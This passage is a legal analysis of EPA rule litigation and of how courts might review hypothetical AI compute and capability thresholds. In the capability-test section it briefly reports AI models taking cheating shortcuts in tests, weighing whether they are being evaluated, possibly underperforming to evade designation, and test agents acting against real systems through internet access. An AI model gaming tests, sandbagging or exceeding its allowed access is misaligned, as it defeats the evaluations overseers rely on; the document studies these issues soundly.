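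Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* describes EPA's request as part of a wider pattern in which the Trump administration has asked courts to vacate rules it no longer wants to defend, which would spare it a full rulemaking. In a rulemaking, EPA would have had to publish its reasons for preferring 12, answer comments, and address the 9.3 study and its advisers' unanimous view. Because those reasons would have contradicted its 2024 findings, EPA would have had to give a fuller explanation than usual under *Fox*.

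The ruling does not prevent EPA from changing the PM2.5 limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter. Brittany Pemberton of the law firm Bracewell (2026) told Law360 that the ruling also helps the current EPA, which can now revise a standard early without the thorough review. For now, the limit remains in force. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA has a 2027 deadline for deciding which areas violate it.

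Pausing a case can also leave a number in force for years without a ruling. The lawsuit against EPA's 2020 decision to keep the number at 12 has been on hold since February 2021. *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act?* criticizes the D.C. Circuit for routinely suspending cases when a new administration says it is reconsidering a rule, and calls the practice a questionable holdover from *Chevron*. Waiting made more sense when courts would defer to the new administration's reading of the statute, but if judges must now find the best reading themselves, a change of President should not affect that reading.

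### Four parts per trillion

In April 2024 EPA set its first national drinking water limits for PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals, some of which are linked to cancer and other diseases. The limit for two of them, PFOA and PFOS, is 4 parts per trillion. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set a health goal, which was zero for both chemicals, and then set the limit as close to that goal as is feasible. EPA chose 4 because it was the lowest concentration that laboratories could reliably measure, so better instruments alone could make the number outdated.

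EPA also set limits of 10 parts per trillion for three other PFAS and a combined limit for mixtures of those three with a fourth, PFBS. For the combined limit, a water system divides the concentration of each chemical by a level that EPA considers safe and adds up the results, which may not exceed 1. Water with 5, 4 and 3 parts per trillion of the three chemicals would fail, although each is well below 10:

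5/10 + 4/10 + 3/10 = 1.2

Water utilities and chemical companies challenged the rule in *American Water Works Association v. EPA*. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the Trump administration decided to defend the two limits of 4 parts per trillion but abandon the others. EPA now argues that its procedure for those other limits was faulty because it decided to regulate the chemicals and proposed their limits at the same time, which denied the public a proper chance to comment on the decision to regulate.

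In September 2025 EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to vacate the limits it had abandoned. It had a stronger motive than in the particle case because it generally cannot loosen a drinking-water limit by writing a new rule. The Act requires each revision of a drinking-water standard to "maintain, or provide for greater" protection of health. JD Supra's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs* explains that vacatur would avoid this requirement because the law would treat the limits as if they had never existed.

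Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War* reports that community groups supporting the rule called the request "an end run" around Congress. Chemical manufacturers replied that Congress's limits on EPA's power to revise a rule protect only lawful rules. The manufacturers are probably right, but the court must decide whether this rule was unlawful, and an agency's admission after an election is weak evidence that it was.

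On January 21, 2026, three judges unanimously refused EPA's request to vacate the limits without full argument. They wrote that the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (Liskow, *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Bid to Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule*). EPA then asked the court to separate the abandoned limits from the rest of the case and put them on hold. The court refused on March 19 without giving reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Motion to Sever Four PFAS Limits From Lawsuit* (2026).

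EPA turned to rulemaking after all, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records two proposals from May 18. One would rescind the abandoned limits, and the other would keep the limits of 4 but give water systems until 2031 to meet them, two years longer than the 2024 rule allowed. If EPA adopts the rescission, a court will have to decide whether the ban on weaker standards also prevents EPA from withdrawing a standard it considers unlawful.

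The utilities want a milder remedy than the chemical companies do. They dispute EPA's finding that a limit of 4 is feasible, but WaterWorld's *Water sector weighs in on legal challenge to EPA PFAS rule* (2026) reports that they asked the judges to send the rule back to EPA without vacating it. Supporters of the rule have cited an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision that upheld EPA's treatment of PFOA and PFOS under the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of contaminated sites. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the decision may help them on some of the procedural arguments. The court heard oral argument in the drinking-water case on September 18 and had not ruled by mid-November, so all the 2024 limits were still in force.

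## A US compute threshold in court: a worked example

No court appears to have reviewed a federal compute threshold yet, so this example is hypothetical. Congress tells an agency to set by rule, and review every year, the training compute above which AI models are "reasonably likely to have catastrophic capabilities". The statute defines these capabilities as the ability to give expert-level help with a weapon that could kill many people, or to carry out a major cyberattack with little human help. Developers of covered models must test them, report the results and keep a safety plan. The agency takes comments during 2027 and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A small developer sues because it thinks the threshold is too low and will cover harmless models, while a safety group sues because it thinks dangerous models will fall below it.

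A proposed California initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would give a commission a similar power. Its criteria for covering a company include training systems with more than 10^26 operations, "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". In SB 53, by contrast, California lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered and asked for yearly recommendations instead, according to a California Assembly analysis.

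### How well compute predicts capability

The agency's best evidence is that models trained with more compute generally do better on tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For models trained by the same method, they assume that capability rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of compute:

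capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training method. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Using ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 points, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

An agency could use this formula to calculate a threshold. Suppose its tests show that models start to manage dangerous tasks at a score 0.39 points above that of a typical model trained with 10^25 operations. With the average k, the threshold is 10^26. But k varied from one Llama generation to another, and the highest and lowest values give different answers:

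With k = 0.20: 10^25 × e^(0.39 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 7 × 10^25

With k = 0.12: 10^25 × e^(0.39 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 2.6 × 10^26

The agency's number lies between the two, so the line-drawing principle would probably protect it if this were the only uncertainty.

Training methods also improve. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Part of the reason is that developers now use compute differently. According to Epoch AI, when the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now rely much more on later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems.

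In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shows that a model's capability can differ greatly from what its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, would suggest. A Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The agency therefore has to count compute from the later stages of training. Even then, two models with the same total compute may differ in capability because their developers divided it differently.

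Distillation makes the total even less informative, because the smaller model may acquire abilities that took far more compute to create. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis of training efficiency for this reason. The agency could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, but a company that distilled a competitor's model would not know how much compute that model used.

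Capability also depends on how much computation a model uses when it answers. A user can let a model work on a task for a minute or a day without changing its training compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits on this computation changes the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can finish. Its results from March 2026 suggest that tests with modest limits understate ability at cyber tasks. An agency that tested under tight limits might call a model harmless even though an attacker who let it use more computation could break into a power company with it.

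Finally, the agency needs to know how much compute developers have used, which they often don't publish. When Epoch AI lacks better information, it infers the compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model it put at 10^26 might have used 5 × 10^25. An agency also can't use such estimates to prove that compute predicts capability, because they are derived from capability scores and the proof would be circular.

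### How many models the threshold covers

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models estimated at 10^25 operations or more and 22 others that might belong there. Only two have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Epoch counts a base model and its later variants as one model, so a rule that counted each variant separately would cover more.

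These projections may be too high. Epoch's middle scenario assumes that the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. But Kaplan reported in December 2026 that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A reply points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

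EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations four days before Kaplan's article appeared. Both statements can be true if other companies use much more compute than Anthropic or if Anthropic's largest models are exceptions. An agency could find out by asking the developers, and a court would expect it to try.

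### How the number drifts

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They get this from the yearly improvement in training methods, which raised b by 0.297:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Something that needs 10^26 operations when the agency chooses its number would later need:

After one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

After two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

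So after two years, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with less than 3 percent of the threshold compute. A model trained with the full 10^26 would then be about 0.6 points more capable than one trained with the same compute two years earlier, or more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. The plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on the Llama generation used to estimate k. After two years, the equivalent of 10^26 could be anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 10^26. The method also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. The rate may also change over time. Epoch AI finds that the best capability scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, though more compute could explain part of that.

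This drift would make the threshold out of date before the rule took effect. The Department of Transportation's rulemakings take 1.5 years on average. At sixfold a year, a threshold based on tests from the start of a rulemaking that long would be almost 15 times too high by the end. Yearly reviews would then limit the error to a factor of six, if the agency finished each one on time. The agency could reduce the error further by choosing the threshold it expected to be right in the middle of the coming year. If tests on the effective date supported a threshold of 10^26, it would set the threshold at about 4 × 10^25, which would be a little low at first and a little high by the next review.

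### The small developer's case

To see how this evidence would work in a lawsuit, suppose the agency has tested 50 models. These results are invented:

| Training compute | Models tested | Models with a catastrophic capability |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 | 20 | 14 (70 percent) |
| 10^25 to 10^26, trained before 2027 | 18 | 1 (6 percent) |
| 10^25 to 10^26, trained in 2027 | 12 | 8 (67 percent) |

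The small developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It wants a threshold of 10^27 because, it says, only the leading companies train at that scale. In October 2026, Sacks made a similar objection to a bill that Anthropic had drafted with a threshold of 10^25. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

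That would be a good argument under a statute about frontier models. The test in this statute is whether a model is likely to be dangerous, and a model that can help build a weapon remains dangerous after larger ones overtake it. The projection of 200 covered models doesn't help the developer much either. It shows the rule will burden many companies, but the agency may be barred from considering that burden if Congress told it to look only at capability.

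The developer can also argue that "reasonably likely" means more likely than not. A court would decide for itself what the phrase allows, and the lobster case shows that an agency may not assume the worst when the statutory test is what is likely. But 70 percent of the tested models above 10^26 have a catastrophic capability, so the agency wins on either reading.

The agency's reasons are easier to attack. If its explanation cites only earlier laws that use 10^26, *Chenery* bars its lawyers from relying on the test results. If the explanation includes a calculation, the developer will point to the lowest value of k, which gives a threshold of 2.6 × 10^26 and would exempt its new model. The agency can reply that this value comes from Llama 3.1 alone and that Ho and colleagues trusted it less than the other two. A court would probably defer to that choice, as the D.C. Circuit did in the ethylene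 oxide case, provided the agency had answered the developer's point in the final rule.

The developer's best argument is that compute is a poor proxy when applied to its kind of model. Epoch AI lists three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, that it thinks used more than 10^25 operations. A future video generator could pass 10^26 without being able to answer a question about chemistry. If the agency covered it anyway and refused to look at its test results, the developer could rely on the MDI case, in which EPA applied a model of a gas to a solid. The developer might win an exemption for video generators this way, but it is unlikely to get the threshold struck down for everyone.

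The developer's case weakens over time. Training methods improve each year, so 10^26 operations produce a more capable model, which gives the agency a reason to lower the threshold.

### The safety group's case

The safety group first argues that Congress must have meant "the training compute above which" to refer to the lowest amount at which models are reasonably likely to be dangerous. Read literally, the phrase would allow even a threshold of 10^30, since any model trained with that much compute would probably be dangerous too. A court would probably accept the group's reading, and the agency would then have to explain why it didn't choose a lower number.

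The agency could answer that only 9 of the 30 tested models between 10^25 and 10^26 (30 percent) have a catastrophic capability. It could say openly that it does not consider 30 percent "reasonably likely" and that Congress left that judgment to the agency. This is a respectable answer if the court accepts that "reasonably likely" gives the agency some discretion.

But eight of those nine models are among the 12 trained in 2027, so two-thirds of the newest models below the threshold are dangerous, almost the same share as above it. The rule will apply to new models, so an average that includes older ones is a poor guide to them. The agency would have used out-of-date evidence to make the threshold seem better at separating dangerous models from safe ones than it is.

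The agency might argue that a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year is too wide to use. The safety group would reply that ignoring the trend amounts to assuming no improvement, which is the bottom of the range. The FCC lost the second cable case over a similar omission. The agency also can't rely on next year's review to excuse a mistake it already knows about, because Congress ordered the review to keep a reasonable number up to date.

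Distillation adds to the group's case. A developer could train one very large model, report it, and then distill it into several smaller ones that the rule doesn't cover. The agency's efficiency estimate would not reflect this, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from it.

### Which objection is strongest

The safety group's evidence about new models below the threshold threatens the agency's case more than anything the small developer has. Courts defer most to predictions that nobody can yet check, but this evidence concerns models that already exist. The agency can test them and ask their developers for compute figures, and *Fox* allows a court to fault an agency for not collecting data it could easily get. The agency can satisfy the small developer by exempting harmless models, but an exemption can't extend the rule to dangerous models it doesn't cover.

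Kaplan's article shows that some leading models used less than 10^26 operations, but the objection still lacks evidence that those models meet this statute's definition of catastrophic capability. The models that meet that definition may all be above the threshold. If the agency's tests showed that, it would have a good defense of 10^26, at least for a year.

The safety group may also have trouble establishing standing, because it is hard to show a concrete injury from a risk that falls on almost everyone. A large developer could make the same argument with better standing. Suppose its model used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and has to comply, while a competitor reached the same capability with 8 × 10^25 and does not. The large developer bears a compliance cost that its competitor avoids, and it can argue that the agency treated two equally dangerous models differently. Without standing, the safety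 group could still petition the agency to lower the threshold.

### A bare rule and a fuller rule

A bare rule would cover every model above 10^26 and no others, which has advantages. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a California policy report, argues that numerical thresholds help keep a policy narrow but are particularly likely to become obsolete. LawAI also thinks compute is the best available basis for a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold, but would combine it with other criteria and make the threshold quick and easy to update.

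The fuller rule keeps 10^26 as the point above which the agency presumes that a model is dangerous, and makes three changes:

- A developer can get an exemption by showing, through tests the agency specifies, that its model lacks the listed capabilities.
- The rule also covers a model trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations if it shows one of those capabilities in the same tests.
- On a fixed date each year, the agency publishes new inputs, recalculates the threshold by a formula in the rule, and either proposes the new number or explains why it is keeping the old one.

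The exemption addresses the small developer's complaint about video generators. The capability test covers the eight dangerous new models that the rule alone misses. The yearly recalculation limits the drift.

The capability test carries its own legal risk. The statute requires the agency to choose an amount of compute, and a court could hold that the agency cannot use test scores to cover models below that amount. The agency could avoid this by setting the threshold itself at 10^25 and exempting models that show no dangerous capability. But then every developer with a model above 10^25 would have to test it, including many small developers, and the agency would need evidence that models at that level are reasonably likely to be dangerous. It would be much better for Congress to expressly authorize the capability test and the exemption. Congress could also borrow the criteria that the California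 Department of Technology lists for California's yearly review.

### What to put in the record

Whichever rule it chooses, the agency should have this material in the record before it issues the rule:

1. Capability tests of models on both sides of the threshold, with results separated by training date and with enough computation allowed for each answer.
2. Compute figures from the developers, divided into pretraining, later training, synthetic data and any larger model used for distillation.
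3. The calculation that leads from the test results to 10^26, repeated with the values of k that critics prefer.
4. An estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient, with its range, and the threshold that each end of the range would imply by the next review.
5. A count of the models and developers covered now and expected later, including harmless models above the threshold and dangerous ones below it.
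6. Reasons for rejecting the main alternatives, such as 10^25, 10^27 and measures other than total compute.
7. Answers to the agency's own scientists and to every serious comment.

Two of the alternatives deserve a careful answer. An agency could cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this definition would capture about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would keep the agency's work manageable. But a dangerous model would fall outside the rule as soon as someone trained another with more than ten times its compute, so the definition doesn't suit this statute. A threshold based on pretraining loss wouldn't suit it either, because each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can't compare the figures directly, and because loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

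Getting the compute figures into a public record will be difficult because developers treat them as trade secrets. The evaluation group METR had a similar problem. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had left out. An agency could likewise publish compute figures in ranges and let the court read the exact ones privately. Withholding the data completely would invite an objection under *Portland Cement*.

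### The chances in court

Each percentage in this table is the author's judgment of the chance that the rule survives on that issue if it has survived the issues above it. The percentages assume that the court hears both objections and that the test results resemble the invented ones above. The thin record contains only the earlier laws that used 10^26 and general evidence that compute predicts capability.

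| Issue | Bare rule, thin record | Bare rule, full record | Fuller rule, full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Reasons and predictions | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| Proxy and updating | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| All three | 34% | 48% | 69% |

The bare rule is strong on authority because it follows the statute exactly. With a thin record, it could easily fail because the agency hasn't explained it adequately. A full record fixes most of that problem but includes test results showing dangerous models just below the threshold, so the rule's chances stay near even. The fuller rule addresses that evidence but is somewhat more likely to lose on authority. Its overall chance of being upheld is close to the roughly two-thirds rate at which appeals judges voted for agencies in Miles and Sunstein's study.

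If Congress expressly authorized the capability test and the exemption, the fuller rule's chance of surviving a challenge to the agency's authority would rise to about 95 percent, and its overall chance of surviving review would rise to about 77 percent. The bare rule's chance of surviving would increase most if nobody with standing raised the safety group's objection.

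## A capability threshold in court: a worked example

The second hypothetical replaces compute with a test score. Congress tells an agency to designate AI models "capable of carrying out a serious cyberattack with little human help" and lets it choose how to test for that ability. The agency writes 100 tasks, such as breaking into a server and stealing a file, and issues a rule designating any model that solves at least 50. Developers of designated models must vet their customers and protect the models' weights from theft. One developer, whose model solves 54 tasks, sues because it thinks 54 is too close to 50 to prove anything.

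### How much a score of 54 proves

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A model that solves 54 of these tasks might solve 48 or 60 of another 100 like them. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation:

√(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

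54 − 9.8 ≈ 44

54 + 9.8 ≈ 64

The interval includes 50. A model that could solve exactly half of all such tasks would have about a one in four chance of scoring 54 or higher, and the developer will argue that its model may be no better than that. The agency will answer that 54 is still the best estimate. If the agency knows nothing else about the model, there is about a 79 percent chance that its true success rate is above 50 percent. That is enough if the statute requires only that a model be more likely than not to qualify, but the agency should have stated in the rule how sure it needed to be.

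The agency might also argue that the margin of error is irrelevant because the rule covers any model that scores 50, and this one did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) helps to answer that argument. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If only the fixed set matters, the agency can make the error as small as it likes by running the test many times. But this statute concerns attacks on real computers, so the agency needs the 100 tasks to represent other tasks like them.

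The table shows both intervals for a score of 54. It uses an example from Miller in which the tasks range evenly from those a model never solves to those it always solves.

| Test | 95% interval for similar tasks | 95% interval for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run | 44.2 to 63.8 | 46.0 to 62.0 |
| 100 tasks, ten runs | 47.8 to 60.2 | 51.5 to 56.5 |
| 400 tasks, one run | 49.1 to 58.9 | 50.0 to 58.0 |
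| 1,000 tasks, one run | 50.9 to 57.1 | 51.5 to 56.5 |

The agency would need about 600 tasks to raise the bottom of the wider interval to 50. Running each task repeatedly helps less. In Miller's example, four runs per task halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it. The benefit also depends on how consistent the model is. NIST found two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent, but the models answered the same question much more consistently in one set than in the other.

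All of these figures depend on the tasks being independent. If 20 of them involve the same kind of server, a model that can handle that kind of server may solve all 20. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test and nearly doubled it on a multilingual mathematics test. If it doubled here, the interval for a single run would be about 34 to 74.

A margin above the threshold would protect developers at lower cost. If the agency designated only models that scored at least 60, a model with a true skill of 50 would have about a 3 percent chance of designation. But a model with a true skill of 55 would escape designation about four times in five. In *Edison Electric*, the court accepted water tests that EPA had designed to miss some toxic samples so that they would seldom flag clean ones as toxic. An agency could make the same choice here if it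 explained why it preferred to err in that direction.

The developer can also complain that a competitor's model scored 48 and escaped. If both models took the same tasks and tended to do poorly on the same ones (a correlation of 0.5), the 95 percent interval for the difference in skill would run from −4 to 16 points, so the competitor's model may be the more dangerous one. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. It also re-analyzed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant. The line-drawing principle allows an agency to treat a 49 and a 50 differently, but it is less help when the agency can't tell which model is less capable.

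### What else moves the score

Adding tasks reduces chance variation but does not correct an error that shifts every score in the same direction. The developer can point to many such errors and quote the government's own experts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

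Leaked questions are the developer's best argument, because a small leak is enough to change the result. Suppose that ten of the tasks had appeared online with their solutions, and the model had learned them in training and solved all ten. It then solved only 44 of the other 90:

44 ÷ 90 ≈ 49 percent

According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a program in July 2026 that keeps its test data away from developers for this reason. The hypothetical agency could do the same and should also check whether models do suspiciously well on its older tasks.

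Faulty tasks can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI once set up a cyber test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. If five of the agency's 100 tasks had that defect, the model solved 54 of the 95 solvable tasks, or 57 percent. An audit of the test could therefore raise the model's score, which the developer that asked for it may not want.

The tools a model can use also affect its score. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given AI agents internet access in a cyber test because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its testing in the fall. An agency that cuts off internet access for safety, or limits how much computation the model can use, may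 get a lower score than an attacker would. It has to decide whether the threshold refers to the model alone or to the model with an attacker's tools, and test every model the same way.

The wording of the instructions can also change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) reports results from a task that tempted models to cheat. With an added line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, but if a test counts a shortcut as a solved task, a line like this could move a model across the threshold.

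Models increasingly suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that in 96 percent of the runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this awareness makes evaluations weaker evidence and will be harder to detect in more capable models.

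The effect on scores is less clear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. Those tests measured safe behavior, so the effect on a cyber test might be much larger or smaller.

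For a capability threshold, the main danger is that a model hides its ability and escapes designation. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, says models could underperform when prompted to, but AISI had found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. Hidden ability would help a safety group challenging a decision not to designate a model, but not the developer whose model scored 54, since it would mean the true score was higher.

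Tests also become too easy. peralice cites an analysis that calls Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. That wouldn't by itself make a 50 percent threshold wrong, because a model doesn't become safe when others match it. But if every new model exceeds the threshold, developers will argue that the tasks are too easy to indicate real danger. The agency can write harder tasks, but 50 percent on a harder test is a different threshold, so it would have to run the same models on both versions to find the equivalent score.

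The agency must still explain why 50 percent on its test means that a model can carry out a serious attack. Showing that security experts rated the tasks as difficult may not be enough. In NIST's study of 22 models, the question writers' difficulty ratings on one science test were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Princeton researchers, who studied 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, told NIST that field reports show a gap between AI agents' benchmark results and their performance in real use. The agency could narrow that gap by having models attack realistic copies of company networks and showing that those that score above 50 percent usually succeed. Without such evidence, it could lose for the same reason EPA lost when it applied a gas model to a solid.

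### The MetLife case

The nearest American precedent for designating a single company as a danger to others comes from finance. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators. FSOC can designate a financial company that isn't a bank, placing it under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. In December 2014, FSOC voted 9–1 to designate MetLife, a large life insurer. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded the designation.

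FSOC had relied on a clause that covers a company if "material financial distress" there "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Congress gave it ten factors to consider:

- how much the company has borrowed
- its off-balance-sheet exposures
- its dealings with other major financial companies
- its importance as a source of credit and ready money
- its importance as a source of credit for poor and minority communities
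- how far it manages assets rather than owning them
- the size, mix and interconnectedness of its business
- how closely other agencies already regulate it
- its financial assets
- its debts, especially short-term ones

FSOC could add any other "risk-related" factor it considered appropriate.

In 2012 FSOC published guidance that sorted these factors into six categories. Three, including size, would show how much damage a company's distress could do. The other three, including borrowing, would show how vulnerable the company was to distress. FSOC also said it would use numerical thresholds, but only to choose which companies to study closely. MetLife reached the close-study stage in July 2013. It met FSOC's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages.

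Collyer first rejected MetLife's argument that its foreign business made it ineligible. She then found that FSOC had departed from its guidance without admitting it, by using all six categories to measure the damage MetLife's distress would cause and by refusing to assess how likely that distress was. FSOC's lawyers insisted at the hearing that this had always been its position. The departures failed the *Fox* test because an agency cannot justify a change it denies making.

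The other departure was in how FSOC assessed the damage. The guidance defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to significantly damage the wider economy. FSOC added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife, such as $30.6 billion in one type of security, and said that the holders "could sustain losses". It did not estimate those losses and refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

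She also faulted FSOC for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. FSOC argued that the statute did not require this and that the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules that would create the costs. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* because the statute's clause on extra factors, like the provision in that case, used the word "appropriate". MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make the company more likely to fail, and FSOC had not responded to that argument.

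Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported that the full opinion remained sealed for about a week after Collyer issued a two-page order. MetLife filed its *Brief for Appellee* (2016) that August, and the D.C. Circuit heard argument in October but never decided the case. After the change of administration, both sides asked the court to dismiss the appeal, which it did in January 2018. Collyer's ruling still stands, but it does not bind other judges.

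Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew, who chaired FSOC, said that the ruling contradicted key lessons of the financial crisis. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, replied in The Washington Times (2016) that Collyer had not decided whether MetLife was a systemic risk, only that FSOC had not reasoned properly. Scott is right about the holding, but Lew's policy concern has merit. The insurer AIG kept strong credit ratings until shortly before the government rescued it in 2008, so a council required to show that distress was likely might not have designated it. FSOC could have dropped the vulnerability test openly, and in 2023 it removed such a test from its guidance.

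The ruling on cost is weaker. Congress let FSOC consider additional factors only if they related to risk, and *Whitman* held that an agency told to protect public health could not also weigh cost. Collyer connected cost to risk through MetLife's argument that the rules might weaken the company, though rules on capital and borrowing are meant to make companies safer. FSOC should still have answered that argument.

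The cyber agency can expect a version of each objection. A score measures what a model could do, much as FSOC's total measured what investors could lose. If the agency tests a model with its safeguards switched off, the developer will say that the agency ignored the public version's refusal to attack anyone, just as FSOC ignored collateral. The agency can reply that users sometimes get around safeguards and that thieves can remove them if they steal the weights, but it needs evidence for this in the record. Congress could also settle the point. *Legal Considerations* notes that Executive Order 14110 counted dangerous models even if their developers supplied them with safeguards.

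The developer may also ask how likely anyone is to use the model for an attack. The hypothetical statute covers models "capable" of an attack, so the agency probably doesn't have to estimate that likelihood unless it has promised to, as FSOC did. The agency should at least consider the cost of designation, unless Congress has told it not to.

### Capability and compute compared

A capability threshold is easier to justify than a compute threshold but harder to apply.

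| Weak point | Training compute | Score on a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the risk | Two steps away, since compute stands in for capability and capability for risk | One step away, if the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Certainty | High, except where developers disagree about what to count | Low near the threshold, where 100 tasks leave a margin of about 10 points |
| Timing | The developer can estimate it before training | Nobody can measure it until a model exists, and it can rise later with better tools |
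| Gaming | Distill a larger model, or dispute which operations count | Prompt the model badly, or retake the test until the score is low |

The two kinds of threshold therefore lead to different lawsuits. Better training methods make a compute threshold too high for everyone, so challengers attack the rule. Errors in a capability test randomly affect developers near the threshold, and each of them can challenge its own result. The agency may win most of these cases and still spend years on them. If the governing statute sets a short deadline for challenging rules, a developer may be able to dispute only how the agency ran the test, not the test itself.

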